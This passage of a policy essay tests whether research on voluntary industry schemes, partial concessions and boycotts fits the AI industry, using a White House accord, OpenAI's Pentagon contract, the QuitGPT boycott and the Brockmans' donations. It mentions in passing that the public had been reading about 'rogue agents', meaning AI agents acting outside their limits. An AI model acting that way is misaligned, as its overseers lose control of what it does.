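A voluntary scheme can weaken the demand for regulation, especially if it covers nearly the whole industry. The White House accord comes close, because most leading American developers signed it. Public opinion so far contradicts the prediction, since most Americans still wanted more regulation after the signing. Malhotra and colleagues' finding may apply better to legislators, who need a reason to postpone a difficult vote, than to a public that had just spent a summer reading about rogue agents.

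Conceding one point can also make a larger demand seem less urgent. The amended Pentagon contract is a partial example. OpenAI quickly gave way on surveillance but not on weapons, though QuitGPT continued its boycott. King's results suggest that such quick concessions are more likely when a story dominates the news. The companies he studied faced pressure from newspapers rather than social media, so the pressure may now rise and fade faster.

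Finally, boycotts can push political spending into channels that are harder to challenge. The Brockmans' donations are only a partial example, because they kept OpenAI's name off the money but were already personal before any boycott began. This finding probably applies to AI more fully than the rest of the research does, since a few people at these companies are rich enough to replace a corporate donation many times over.
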